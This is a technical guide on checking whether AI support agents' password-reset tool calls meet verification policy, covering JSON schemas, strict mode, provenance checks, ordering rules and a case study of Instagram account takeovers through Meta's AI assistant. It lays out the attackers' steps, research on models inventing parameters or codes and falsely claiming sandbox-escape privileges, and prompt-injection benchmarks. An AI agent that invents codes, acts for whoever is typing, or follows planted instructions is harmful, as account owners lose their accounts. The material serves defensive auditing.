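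Some agents hand part of a job to another agent, called a sub-agent. The main agent's list may then contain only `delegate(task="reset the password for A-1042")`, while the reset call is in the sub-agent's list. The harness has to record both lists under one conversation identifier. In the procedure, `call.agent` for the reset must be the sub-agent, since it issued the call and may have a different role from the main agent.

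A log may keep only the first few hundred characters of each call. If the text breaks off before any `verification_code` appears, the checker can't determine whether the call included one, and it should report that instead of a violation. In strict mode, Anthropic's models write required fields before optional ones, so an optional `verification_code` is more likely to be cut off.

The model's own output can also be incomplete. AWS's *Anthropic Claude tool use* describes a streaming option that sends arguments without checking that they are valid JSON, so a response that reaches its length limit may stop mid-parameter. In that case the function never received the full arguments, whereas you can't tell from a shortened log whether the function received them.

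Masking causes the opposite error. Security teams often replace codes in logs with text like "[REDACTED]", and the placeholder test then flags every proper reset. If the mask also replaces empty strings, resets with and without a code look the same in the log. To avoid this, the logging system can record whether the field was blank before masking it.

### What a schema can require

Developers describe a tool's parameters in JSON Schema, a standard notation for the structure of JSON data. JSON Schema's *object* defines every field as optional unless its name appears in the `required` list, and data without a required field is invalid. A field set to null counts as present, but if the schema requires a string, null fails because it has the wrong type. An empty string passes because it is still a string.

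The table shows what different schemas for `verification_code` would accept. The six-digit version uses the pattern `^[0-9]{6}$`, where `^` and `$` stop it from matching six digits inside a longer string.

| Value | Optional string | Required string | Required, string or null | Required, six digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Valid | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid |
| `null` | Invalid | Invalid | Valid | Invalid |
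| `""` | Valid | Valid | Valid | Invalid |
| `"N/A"` | Valid | Valid | Valid | Invalid |
| `"000000"` | Valid | Valid | Valid | Valid |

A schema doesn't block invalid arguments unless a program enforces it. The schema for `reset_password` defines `verification_code` as an optional string, so the null in call 2 was invalid, but the harness never validated the arguments. The function ran because its `verification_code` parameter defaults to `None`, which is also how Python represents a null.

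### What strict mode guarantees

Strict mode limits the model to output that fits the schema, so the model can't finish a call without filling every required field. Anthropic also guarantees that the tool's name is one of those offered. This doesn't show that the role condition is met, because the harness may have offered a tool that the policy forbids.

Anthropic's models can still leave out optional fields in strict mode, whereas OpenAI's write a null, which is why the procedure tests for both.

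An operator can't assume that strict mode was on. In OpenAI's Chat Completions interface, strict mode is off unless the developer asks for it. In its Responses interface, OpenAI tries to convert the tool's schema to a strict one, and if that fails, it continues without strict mode and reports `strict: false`. OpenAI also turns strict mode off when a fine-tuned model makes several calls in one response.

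Developers using Anthropic's API turn on strict mode separately for each tool, for up to 20 tools per request. The strict schemas in a request can have at most 24 optional parameters in total. Anthropic suggests reserving strict mode for tools where a malformed call would cause real problems. For a support agent, these would include the password reset tool.

Both providers say that even in strict mode, the output may not fit the schema if the model refuses a request for safety reasons or the response reaches its length limit. Before running any tool calls, the harness should check why the model stopped.

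More importantly, strict mode can't guarantee that a value is true. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* warns that the model always tries to fit the schema and may invent values when the input is unrelated to the fields. Suppose a developer makes the code a required string of six digits, and Mara asks for a reset before she has received a code. The model should ask her for it. But if the model calls the tool anyway, it has to write six digits, so the test for a missing parameter passes.

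If the schema allows null, a model making the same mistake can leave the field blank, and the checker will find it. This is a good reason to allow null, particularly when the tool doesn't check codes itself. OpenAI similarly suggests instructing the model in the prompt to return empty parameters when the input doesn't fit the task. The case for a mandatory code is stronger when the tool does check codes, because it would reject both a null and an invented code. The mandatory field then mainly prevents a wasted call.

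### When the policy accepts something other than a code

The procedure uses one list of required parameters for each tool, which is wrong for tools that accept different kinds of proof. Google Cloud's *Method* documents one such tool, `accounts.resetPassword`, which accepts either `oobCode`, a code that Google generated earlier for this purpose, or the account's email address and current password. The method's name is misleading, because the call changes the password only if it includes `newPassword`. A call that contains only the code returns the code's type and leaves the code unused.

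A rule that demands `oobCode` in every call flags customers who properly gave their old password. It also counts calls that only look up a code as resets, which makes the violation rate seem lower than it is. For an operator whose policy accepts both kinds of proof, the corrected rule is:

```text
given(p) = p is in args and is neither null nor empty

if not given("newPassword"):
    no password change, so nothing to check
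else if given("oobCode") and not placeholder(args["oobCode"]):
    condition met by a code
else if given("email") and given("oldPassword"):
    condition met by the old password
else:
    violation
```

The placeholder test applies only to the code, because "unknown" could be someone's actual password. The rule also requires both the email address and the old password.

The policy still determines which branches belong in the rule. If Mara's company accepts only emailed codes, a change made with the old password is a violation, even though Google's method carries it out. The operator should then delete that branch. The simple rule is correct for some tools. For example, the `mt5_password_reset` function in binaryapi's *MT5*, the manual for a Python library that manages trading accounts, requires a `verification_code` and accepts no alternative. The caller gets the code by running `verify_email`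 first.

JSON Schema can express the conditional rule too. JSON Schema's *Applying Subschemas Conditionally* describes the `if` and `then` keywords, which apply one schema only when the data fits another:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "if": { "required": ["newPassword"] },
  "then": {
    "anyOf": [
      { "required": ["oobCode"] },
      { "required": ["email", "oldPassword"] }
    ]
  }
}
```

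This version checks only whether the fields are present, so it would need types and patterns to exclude nulls and blanks. An `if` that tests whether `action` equals "reset_password" also succeeds when `action` is missing, because the test applies only to fields that exist. Listing `action` as required inside the `if` prevents this.

Developers generally can't use such conditions in strict mode. A comparison by dottxt, which sells a competing product, marks `if`, `then` and `else` as unsupported by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's Gemini. In the OpenAI forum thread *oneOf, allOf Usage has problems with strict mode*, a developer reported that OpenAI rejected a schema with three alternative lists of required fields in strict mode but accepted it outside strict mode. A reply in another thread there, *Need Help with Conditional Optional Fields in OpenAI JSON Schema*, suggests letting the conditional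 field be null. The schema then no longer enforces the condition, so a checker has to enforce it.

A developer can keep the condition in a strict schema by giving the evidence its own field. For example, a required `proof` field could accept either an object with a code or an object with an email address and an old password. OpenAI and Anthropic both allow alternatives inside a field, though OpenAI doesn't allow them at the top level of a schema. The model must then supply one complete set of evidence, but it may make one up if it has neither.

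### How much the check is likely to find

Models seldom break a tool's schema, even when a task gives them reason to. *HALLPERM* (Alam, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 models six invented tools. Five of the tools had risky parameters, such as `delete` on a file tool and `bcc` on a messaging tool, which the server would have accepted but the model's copy of the schema left out. The tasks called for these parameters, for example by asking the model to secretly send someone a copy of a chat. The sixth tool, a weather lookup, was a control.

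The researchers worded each request in four ways and used two system prompts. One prompt told the model to try its best even if the documented parameters didn't cover the task, and the other forbade undocumented parameters. Models used a risky undocumented parameter in six of the resulting 768 instances (0.78%). All six came from three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and two versions of Qwen2.5. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since replaced, never used one. The rate was 0.93% with the first prompt and 0.60% with the stricter one, but with so few cases that difference could easily be chance.

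The study counted parameters that models added, so the 0.78% figure doesn't estimate how often a model leaves the code out of a reset, an omission the schema allows. The result does suggest that a checker which only compares calls with their schemas will pass nearly all of them, including unauthorised ones, so passing it is weak evidence that an agent followed the policy. The missing-parameter check is more useful because it takes its requirements from the policy, but it can only detect a problem when the model leaves a required parameter out.

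Alam and colleagues also examined the text that models wrote alongside their calls. A model judge found that this text claimed some special privilege in about 66% of instances. In one case, the model wrote that its code would run outside its sandbox, the restricted area meant to contain it, but the call contained only the code. The requests asked for such privileges, so some models may have been repeating the user's words. A false claim like this isn't an authorisation violation, because the call didn't do what the model said.

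Older studies suggest that a model missing a needed value will often supply one anyway. In *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (2025), Xiong, Huang and colleagues deleted one detail from each user's request and compared the resulting calls with correct ones. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model from 2022, gave values that departed from the task in 58% to 59% of those tests, compared with 18% to 20% when the researchers only changed the format of tool results. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of agent failures, describes a taxonomy that puts missing and invented parameters in a single category. However, a checker can tell from the arguments that a parameter is missing, but not that one was invented.

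An operator running a strong model in strict mode should therefore expect few flags and should investigate any sudden increase, which may be caused by a mistake in the rule. For example, if one in ten resets properly uses the old password instead of a code, and one in a hundred has no proof, then about ten of every eleven flags from a rule that always requires a code would be wrong.

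## Checking that the code is genuine and belongs to the account

A call with six digits in `verification_code` passes the check for a missing parameter, wherever the digits came from. Mara may have read them in her email, but the model may have made them up, copied them from another part of the conversation or passed on a thief's guess. To rule out the last three, a checker has to compare the code with the company's record of issued codes and confirm that it belongs to the account being reset. It also has to confirm that the code and the new password went to an address already on file for that account.

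### How a false code gets into the call

A model may invent a code when it has a field to fill but no value for it. Xiong and colleagues tested a model on requests that lacked a detail, but that model is too old to show how often a current support agent would invent a code.

An operator can measure how often its agent invents a code by testing it with simulated customers who ask for a reset but never supply a code, while the tools respond as usual. The agent may keep asking for the code, decline to help, or call `reset_password` with the code field either blank or filled with six digits. Any digits must be invented, because nothing in the conversation contains a code. If the agent never invents a code in 300 runs, the true rate is probably below 1%, since the upper 95% confidence limit for an event that never occurred is about three divided by the number of runs.

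With small changes, the test can also measure other errors. In one version, the customer mentions a six-digit order number, which the agent may copy into the code field. In another, the customer claims that a colleague has already accepted the code, and the agent may act on that claim. Each error needs a separate count, because an agent that never invents digits may still copy them.

A policy-permissive tool accepts any six digits, but a tool that checks codes properly rarely accepts an invented one, since a single guess at six random digits has a one-in-a-million chance of being right. However, an attacker who gets ten tries on each of 100,000 accounts can expect about one success, so the service has to limit wrong guesses across all accounts as well as on each one.

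A copied code can be harder to detect than an invented one. Suppose a developer leaves a debugging field in `send_code`, so its result includes the code as well as `sent: true`. The model can then put the right digits into `check_code` and `reset_password` before Mara has opened her email. The company issued the code for her account and sent it to her address, and the code passed its check. But the policy requires the customer to return the code, and she never did. A thief in the chat would have got the same reset. The five conditions work only if the agent can get the code only from the customer.

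A checker can test for this by searching the results of earlier tool calls for the code's digits. For a support agent, a match in any result returned before the customer typed the code is grounds for a flag. The same test would be wrong for a personal assistant with access to its user's mailbox. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to log in to a website. The website emails a code and tells the agent to fetch it, so the agent has to take the code from a tool result.

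### Comparing the code with the issuing record

The service that issues codes should keep a record of each one. For Mara's code it might look like this:

```json
{
  "account_id": "A-1042",
  "code_hash": "9f2c...",
  "destination": "mara@example.com",
  "issued_at": "2026-12-01T13:58:10Z",
  "accepted_at": "2026-12-01T14:01:32Z"
}
```

The record contains a hash of the code, a scrambled form that the service can compare but not easily reverse. To look up a code from a reset, the checker hashes it the same way and searches for a record with that hash and account.

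The search has to use both the code and the account, because six digits don't identify an account. If 2,000 codes are live at once, a random guess matches one of them about 0.2% of the time, which is 2,000 times the chance of matching Mara's. If `check_code` looked up only the digits, a thief could also use a code issued for their own account on Mara's.

Without access to this record, a checker has to rely on the `valid: true` that `check_code` returned. That is good evidence if the function works. An operator can test this by regularly submitting a wrong code for a test account, and a correct code with the wrong account, and confirming that the function rejects both.

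The `accepted_at` field preserves the original decision, so an auditor can check on Friday whether a code was accepted for a reset on Tuesday. Running `check_code` again wouldn't be reliable, because if codes work only once, the function will now reject a code that it properly accepted.

### Matching the account in each call

Each value in a reset can be genuine and the reset still unauthorised, if the values belong to different accounts. In this list, a thief proves that he owns his own account and then asks for Mara's:

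| | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `find_account(email="thief@example.net")` | `account_id: "A-7781"`, `email_on_file: "thief@example.net"` |
| 2 | `send_code(account_id="A-7781", destination="thief@example.net")` | `sent: true` |
| 3 | `check_code(account_id="A-7781", code="550318")` | `valid: true` |
| 4 | `find_account(email="mara@example.com")` | `account_id: "A-1042"`, `email_on_file: "mara@example.com"` |
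| 5 | `reset_password(account_id="A-1042", verification_code="550318", deliver_to="thief@example.net")` | `status: "reset"` |

The code passed its check, the address is on file and the account number came from the company's own database, so a checker that only looked for each value in earlier results would approve this reset. The checker has to start from the account being reset, A-1042, and accept only evidence about that account. It would then reject the reset, because no code for A-1042 ever passed a check.

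The checker can make this comparison from the tool-call list alone, without knowing who anybody is. It shouldn't flag every conversation that involves two accounts, because Mara may have one for work and one for home. If she returns a separate code for each, both resets are authorised.

The comparison can also go wrong when tools use different formats for the same identifier. If one function takes "A-1042" and another takes the number 1042, the checker must convert between them, or it will flag every proper reset. If a customer requested the code on the company's website before opening the chat, the list has no `send_code` call, and only the issuing record shows which account the code was for.

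### Matching the destination with the contacts on file

In a password reset, the code and the new password must both go to addresses on file for the account. A thief who receives the code can pass the check himself. He can also get into the account if the new password is sent to him, no matter who passed the check.

The list sometimes contains what a checker needs. In the proper reset at the start, `find_account` returned `email_on_file: "mara@example.com"`, and both destinations matched it. But this comparison works only if the lookup came before any change of address in the conversation, and it can't detect a change that a thief made in an earlier conversation. To detect that, the checker needs a history of the account's contacts that shows when each was added and how the owner confirmed it. An operator can then, for example, refuse resets to addresses less than a week old.

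Some lookup tools return a masked address, such as "m\*\*\*@example.com", so that the agent can't disclose the full one. A checker can't use the mask to confirm a match, since both "mallory@example.com" and "mara@example.com" fit it. The comparison then has to take place in the database.

Email addresses should match exactly, apart from capital letters and stray spaces. A comparison that allows for typing errors would also accept "mara@examp1e.com", which has the digit 1 in place of the letter l and which a thief could register.

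Checking is also harder when the agent calls `send_code` more than once in a conversation. Suppose the agent sends one code to Mara's address and, when the thief complains that it never arrived, sends another to his. The thief returns a valid code. The list shows both destinations but not which code went to which, because each call returned only `sent: true`. If the checker requires only that one of the codes went to an address on file, it will pass the reset. A checker that has only the list should require every destination to be on file. The issuing record would show where the code the thief used was sent.

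Put together, the tests look like this:

```text
for each reset_password call r:
    if no check_code call has r's account, r's code and the result valid:
        record(r, "no accepted code for this account")

    contacts = contacts_on_file(r.account_id, at = start of conversation)
    issued = issuing_record(r.account_id, r.verification_code)

    if issued is empty:
        record(r, "code never issued for this account")
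    else if issued.destination not in contacts:
        record(r, "code went to an address not on file")

    if r.deliver_to not in contacts:
        record(r, "password went to an address not on file")
```

An operator who can't give the checker access to both databases can still run part of it.

| Question | Tool-call list alone | Other records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Did `check_code` accept this code for this account? | Yes | None |
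| Did the company issue this code for this account? | Only if `check_code` is reliable | Issuing record |
| Did the code go to an address on file? | Only if a lookup returned the full address before any change | Issuing record and contact history |
| Did the password go to an address on file? | Only if a lookup returned the full address before any change | Contact history |
| Did the customer supply the code? | No | Transcript |

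A developer can make some of these comparisons unnecessary. If `send_code` and `reset_password` accept only the account number and look up the address themselves, the agent cannot enter a different one. The operator then has to protect the function that changes an address, because that becomes the thief's only way to redirect a reset.

### Provenance checks

An argument's provenance is the source of its value. A provenance check sets a permitted source for each argument and rejects values from anywhere else. It can catch invented or redirected values without a list of bad values.

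ToolFence, a system by Li and colleagues, derives an agent's permissions from the user's request by sorting tool parameters into three classes. A model assigns each parameter's class based on the request and the tools' schemas. The model is never given emails, web pages or tool results, so text planted in them can't influence the assignment. Ordinary code then checks every proposed call against the assigned classes before the call runs.

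- A parameter fixed in advance must equal an exact value from the user's request or from a trusted record that the harness stored before the agent began.
- A derived parameter must equal a value in a named field that a named tool returned earlier in the session. If that tool hasn't run, the call fails.
- A free parameter can have any value, because nothing sensitive depends on it.

For instance, the recipient and amount of a payment might be fixed in advance. If a bill names the recipient, the recipient is taken from the result of reading that bill. An email that gives another account number can't change the recipient or the amount, even if the agent has read it.

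The parameters of `reset_password` need some care, because the person making the request may be a thief.

| Parameter | Class | Permitted source | Risk with a looser class |
|---|---|---|---|
| `account_id` | Derived | The account for which `check_code` accepted a code | A thief proves one account and resets another |
| `verification_code` | Derived | The code that `check_code` accepted | The model invents or copies a code |
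| `deliver_to` | Fixed in advance | The contacts on file before the conversation | The password goes to an address the thief typed |

None of the three is free. A parameter for a greeting in the email to Mara would be.

Two of these classes require changes to the example tools. `check_code` returns only `valid: true`, so neither an account nor a code can be derived from its output. A developer could make it return the account number and a single-use receipt, and have `reset_password` require the receipt. An invented receipt, or one for someone else's account, would then fail. ToolFence can tie a value to one case in this way. In one of the paper's examples, a code collected for order O99 can't authorise an action on order O17.

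The delivery address can't be one of the fixed values that ToolFence stores before the agent starts, because a support agent doesn't know which account is involved until the customer gives a name or an address. The harness would instead have to fetch the contacts once it has identified the account, and keep that copy for the rest of the conversation. Deriving `deliver_to` from `email_on_file` is simpler, but if a thief has changed the address on file, a second lookup would return the thief's address.

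### What the tests of provenance checks found

Argument checks accounted for about half of ToolFence's protection in one experiment. Li and colleagues used planted text and false memories from Agent Security Bench, a set of attacks on agents, against an agent running on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024. The attacks succeeded 45.4% of the time against the undefended agent and 5.1% of the time with the full ToolFence system. Without the argument checks, but with the restrictions on tools still in place, they succeeded 24.0% of the time. The agent completed almost the same share of its tasks with the argument checks (44.3%) as without them (45.0%).

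Another experiment used 285 unauthorised proposals and 227 legitimate ones. Checking the tool alone blocked 31 of the unauthorised proposals, and checking the source of each argument blocked 23 more. Requiring the right stage of the task blocked 113, and limiting how often the agent could use each permission blocked another 113. The full system allowed every legitimate proposal. The researchers had added many wrong-stage and repeated calls, so these counts don't show that checking the source of arguments matters less than the other checks.

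The five unauthorised proposals that got through matter more for a support agent. All came from a single banking task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as that of a new landlord. The check passed because the number came from a permitted source. Li and colleagues call this an intrinsic limitation of checking provenance. It was rare in their tests, but a thief who asks a support agent for someone else's password supplies the destination in his own message every time. A provenance check that accepts the customer's message as a source for `deliver_to` provides no protection against him.

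ToolFence was also weaker against attacks that spread their instructions over many records. On AgentLAB, a benchmark of such attacks, it cut the attacks' success rate on Qwen3-max from 76.3% to 29.4%. It also slowed the agent down, raising the average time per task from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds in a sample of 200 tasks.

AgentCap (Suresh and Gao, 2026) is more lenient about sources. It rejects a protected argument only if all the support for its value comes from untrusted content, so an account number that appears in both a suspicious email and the user's request passes. The operator decides which sources to trust, and Suresh and Gao acknowledge that their system can't compensate if the operator trusts the wrong source. The operator of a support agent would have to treat the customer's messages as untrusted for `deliver_to`.

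AgentCap also lowers an agent's trust score after each refused call. By default, an agent loses permission to change anything after two refusals in a row, and all permissions after three. This can stop an agent hijacked by planted text. In customer support, however, a thief could deliberately trigger refusals, and if all conversations shared one score, he could shut the agent down for everyone.

Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap with GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 on 949 attacks from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted instructions. The attack success rate fell for both models on both benchmarks, reaching zero with GPT-5.4. Each figure comes from a single run.

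*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, uses a model to label each argument's source while the agent is working, and fixed rules decide what to do about the label. Before deployment, a program that searches for logical counterexamples checks the rules for gaps and contradictions. A model can recognise that "the address on my last order" refers to a particular address, which an exact comparison can't. But if the label is wrong, a correct rule gives the wrong answer. In the paper's tests on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark of changing tasks, attacks succeeded less often with ActGov and the agents could still do their work. A reset has little need for this flexibility, because codes, account numbers and addresses are exact strings.

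Like Li and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues assume that the user's initial request is genuine. The benchmarks are built on the same assumption, so an attack success rate of zero on AgentDojo doesn't show that a system would stop an impostor in a support chat.

### The Instagram account takeovers

Impostors in a support chat took over thousands of Instagram accounts in the spring of 2026. In March, Meta announced that its AI support assistant would serve all Facebook and Instagram accounts and could reset passwords, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. Hackers found the flaw that month, according to GigaLaw's *Hackers Exploit Instagram Bug to Change Passwords for 34,000 Accounts*, a summary of New York Times reporting. The Office of the Maine Attorney General lists 17 April as the date of the breach. Meta discovered it 44 days later, on 31 May, as instructions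 for the attack were spreading on Telegram.

Those instructions included videos. Krebs on Security (2026) and Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026), in *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by tricking Meta AI support chatbot*, describe much the same steps:

1. The attacker used a VPN, which disguises a computer's location, to appear to be near the account owner's home. This avoided Instagram's automatic protections.
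2. He requested a password reset and chose to chat with the assistant.
3. He asked the assistant to link the account to a new email address, which was his own.
4. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address.
5. He typed the code into the chat, and the assistant displayed a button for resetting the password.
6. He chose a new password and took over the account.

Franceschi-Bicchierai confirmed that the code had arrived in the public mailbox shown in one of the videos. The attackers never needed access to the owner's email.

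The stolen accounts included the Obama White House account, which had apparently been inactive since 2017, and those of the cosmetics chain Sephora and the chief master sergeant of the US Space Force. Krebs on Security reported that attackers posted pro-Iranian images on some accounts. They also took short usernames, with a claimed resale value of more than half a million dollars.

#### A missing check or a persuaded chatbot

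Meta blamed a bug in a separate code path, which left the requester's address unchecked, whereas many press reports say attackers tricked a chatbot. Whittaker (2026), who first reported the company's filing in Maine, writes in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* that hackers got the bot to send codes to their own addresses "simply by asking it".

The attackers' messages support Meta's explanation in one respect. The request in 404 Media's report begins "Just link my new email address" and gives a username and an address. It contains no false story, planted instruction or claim of authority. If that request was enough, the attack worked because no code enforced the rule, not because the attackers persuaded a model to break a rule it would otherwise have followed.

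Meta's statement that the tool "functioned as intended" is harder to accept. The assistant passed on a destination address from a stranger's message, and the only protection was an address comparison elsewhere, which didn't happen. The assistant was a confused deputy, acting with Meta's authority for whoever was typing. Meta's letter doesn't include the assistant's tool calls or instructions, which would show whether the model had also been told to compare the addresses. Before relaunching the tool, Meta planned to make the recovery system verify the address before any reset, which would work whatever the model did.

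#### How many accounts

Meta told Maine that 20,225 people were affected. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* describes this as Meta's upper bound, because some of the people who used the links may have been the accounts' real owners. However, Whittaker gives the number as "at least" 20,225, and The New York Times' *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (2026) gives a much larger figure from internal documents.

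The totals probably count different things. Meta's letter to Nebraska counts only users whose passwords were reset through the tool, who had no two-factor login and whose accounts an intruder had probably entered. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* reports, citing the Times, that attackers compromised about 20,000 accounts. Thousands more users had their usernames changed or temporarily lost control of their profiles.

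Meta's figure is too narrow to serve as a count of authorisation violations. It leaves out cases where a link went to an unregistered address but two-factor login kept the attacker out. Near-misses, in which the owner received the link, are also violations, so an upper bound on thefts isn't an upper bound on violations.

#### Whether two-factor login stopped the attack

Most reports of the attack agree that two-factor login protected users. Meta told Nebraska that an attacker could log in after a reset only if the owner hadn't enabled two-factor login. Krebs on Security reports that the hackers who released the video also said their method failed on accounts that had it enabled. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* adds that attackers could still request resets for these accounts but couldn't take them over.

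There is at least one conflicting report. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* reported that Jane Manchun Wong, a researcher known for finding unreleased features in apps, said she lost a secondary account despite having two-factor login. Her case may have involved another method or a later version of the attack. The hackers had good reason to exaggerate what their method could do, so their admission that it failed is fairly strong evidence that two-factor login usually worked.

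#### After the discovery

Meta disabled the support tool the day it discovered the attacks and cancelled the reset links the tool had already sent. It also made affected users pass a security check before they could log in again. But Wong and others reported new thefts after Meta announced a fix. Members of one Telegram channel claimed that Meta had only removed a button from the app and that scripts could still reach the assistant behind it. If so, the fix lacked complete mediation, the principle that every route to an action must go through the same check.

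Meta also began a review of similar recovery systems on its other platforms. The internal documents that The New York Times obtained record a decision to leave all products on and pause one experiment, named "IG Forgot Password Chat".

### Why a missing-code check could have passed these resets

Meta hasn't published the functions that its assistant called, but the steps in the videos translate easily into the tools of the reset example:

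| | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `send_code(account_id="A-1042", destination="thief@example.net")` | `sent: true` |
| 2 | `check_code(account_id="A-1042", code="418826")` | `valid: true` |
| 3 | `reset_password(account_id="A-1042", verification_code="418826", deliver_to="thief@example.net")` | `status: "reset"` |

The reset contains a real code, so a checker that looks for a missing parameter finds nothing wrong. Most of the stronger tests pass as well:

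| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent's role may use `reset_password` | Pass |
| The call contains a code | Pass |
| The company issued that code for that account | Pass |
| Every call has the same account | Pass |
| The customer supplied the code | Pass |
| The code passed its check before the reset, unexpired and unused | Pass |
| The code and the new password went to a contact already on file | Fail |

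Only the condition on addresses failed. The attacker chose the mailbox, so having the code proved only that he could read his own email.

Meta's version, in which the tool sent a reset link, leads to the same condition. A function that sends a link may have no code parameter, which would leave a missing-code check with nothing to examine. But the call still contains the link's destination, which a checker can compare with the contacts on file.

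An audit could have made that comparison long before 31 May. A nightly query for resets whose link or code went to an address that was not on file the day before would have found the first theft by the next morning. The query needs only a log that includes destinations and a database that keeps old contacts, so it can run without a model or a transcript.

Some of the flagged customers would have been genuine. People often need account recovery because they have lost their old email address, and Krebs on Security quotes a description of the assistant that lists relinking a lost address among its tasks. An honest request looks exactly like the attackers' request. The company therefore needs a separate route for these customers, with evidence that a thief can't supply, such as a code sent to a phone number that the owner registered earlier. The checker needs a matching branch that accepts the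 new address only when that evidence is on record.

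## Checking that verification came before the reset

When a reset call contains a code, a checker can look the code up, but some tool calls don't include the proof of verification. In the retail tasks of *τ-bench*, for example, the agent identifies the customer with one call, and the later call that fetches an order contains only the order number. Suppose Mara's company builds its tools the same way, so that `reset_password` takes only `account_id` and `deliver_to`. The proof is then an earlier `check_code` call that returned `valid: true`. Resets with and without that proof can have identical arguments, so the checker has to read the earlier calls.

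### The rule as a sentence, a formula and a program

Before the agent resets an account's password, a `check_code` call for the same account must have returned `valid: true`.

Researchers often write such rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls it the dominant specification language in work on verifying LLM agents. The past-time form refers only to events that have already happened, so the same formula suits an audit and a gate. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, use it to require approval before any destructive action. With the names changed, their formula covers the reset:

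```text
□ ∀a. ( reset(a) → ◆ verified(a) )
```

The symbol □ means "at every point in the record", ∀a means "for every account a", and ◆ means "at some point up to now". The event `verified(a)` occurs when a `check_code` call for account a returns `valid: true`. Because the verification and reset events both use the letter a, verifying one account can't justify resetting another.

A short program can apply the rule by keeping a table of verified accounts:

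```python
verified = set()          # (conversation, account) pairs

for e in events:          # check_code and reset_password only, in time order
    key = (e.conversation, e.account_id)
    if e.kind == "result" and e.tool == "check_code" and e.valid is True:
        verified.add(key)
    elif e.kind == "call" and e.tool == "reset_password":
        if key not in verified:
            record(e, "reset before verification")
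```

The program treats a call and its result as two events because a model can request `check_code` and `reset_password` in one response. The model then requests the reset before it receives the result of the code check, so the program flags the reset even if the code turns out to be valid. A result doesn't include the account, so the logging step has to copy the account from the call with the same identifier. The program tests for `is True` because a tool might return the text "false", which Python counts as true in an ordinary `if`.

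The table has to include the conversation. Otherwise, once Mara had typed her code in her own chat, a thief in another chat could get her password reset.

### Four lists

The table below applies the rule to four lists, along with three weaker rules that a developer might write by mistake.

| List | Calls, in order | `check_code` anywhere | `check_code` came first | First, same account | Full rule |
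|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right order | `check_code` for A-1042: valid; reset A-1042 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Reverse order | Reset A-1042; `check_code` for A-1042: valid | Pass | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Different account | `check_code` for A-7781: valid; reset A-1042 | Pass | Pass | Flag | Flag |
| Failed check | `check_code` for A-1042: not valid; reset A-1042 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Flag |

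An agent that does the reset before verification makes the same calls, and leaves the database in the same state, as one that verifies first. But if the code had been wrong, a thief would already have had the account. A failed check is the easiest case to miss, because the list of calls still shows verification for the right account before the reset.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar rule for the retail tasks. Before the agent fetches an order, it must have looked up the customer by email, the lookup must have succeeded, and the customer it found must own the order. Checking ownership requires the database, since an order number doesn't show whose order it is. The example covers only lookup by email, but the shop's policy also accepts a name and zip code, so a complete rule needs a second branch.

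The paper describes a run in which a customer, Sofia Li, asked to return a camera. The agent fetched and disclosed the order details without first identifying her, although a second model was checking its output against the policy. Without enforcement, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with the coded rules 77.4% of the time and GPT-5 83.7%. These figures cover all the rules, not only those about the order of steps, and both models now have successors.

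Two later systems extend the approach. *AgentLTL* (2026) scores the order of an agent's calls with a fixed metric. *MENTOR* (2026) also covers restrictions that depend on what a tool returned, as in the list with the failed check.

### What the log has to contain

An ordering rule works only if the log reliably records the earlier event. Kekatos and colleagues tested five general rules that required approval before a risky action on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark. The rules flagged 70.1% of the attacks that had succeeded against GPT-4o, but also 29.3% of 123 harmless runs. In AgentDojo, the user writes one message at the start and can't approve anything later, so the logs contained no approvals and the rules flagged every action of a risky type.

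The reset rule would also flag every reset, including Mara's, if customers entered their codes on the company's website and the harness didn't log it. In 52.5% of 1,980 recorded *τ-bench* runs, Kekatos and colleagues found that the user gave explicit permission before the mutating call, always in a message. None of the benchmark's 26 tools records an approval, so a checker that reads only the tool-call list would miss these approvals.

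An attacker may also be able to forge the earlier event. In another test, the researchers allowed payments only to payees that had appeared earlier in the account's data. They then added one line, formatted like an account record, that named the attacker. The rule then passed 94% of the 403 banking runs it had previously flagged. When they accepted a payee only from the result of a lookup that the agent had actually made, the rule passed none of those runs, even with the planted line, and still caught as many attacks as before. For resets, a customer can type `valid: true` into a chat window, so the program should add an account to its table only when a result's identifier matches a `check_code` call that the harness ran.

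### Expiry

The rule so far treats a verification as permanent, but two time limits should apply. The first limits the time between sending the code and checking it. `check_code` should enforce this limit, and an auditor can use the issuing record to confirm that it was met. The second limits the time between the successful check and the reset. Suppose Mara verifies herself on a shared computer at 14:01 and leaves the chat open, and at 16:00 someone else sits down and asks for a reset. The code had not expired when Mara typed it, so only the second limit can stop this reset. The operator has to choose the length of the second limit, and this example uses 10 minutes.

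In the formula, the limit is a window on the past, ◆[0, 10 min]. Kekatos and colleagues ran rules of this kind through MonPoly, an existing program that checks logs against temporal formulas. When consent lasted 24 hours, a data export made 12 hours after consent passed the check, and one made after 48 hours failed. Export passed again once the user renewed consent. The researchers had to write these logs themselves, because none of the three attack benchmarks they examined recorded real times.

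An operator whose log contains only the order of calls can't check expiry either. If the log uses local time and the clocks go back an hour between a check and a reset 70 minutes later, it will show a gap of 10 minutes. Logging in UTC, which has no summer time, prevents this.

### Single use and replay

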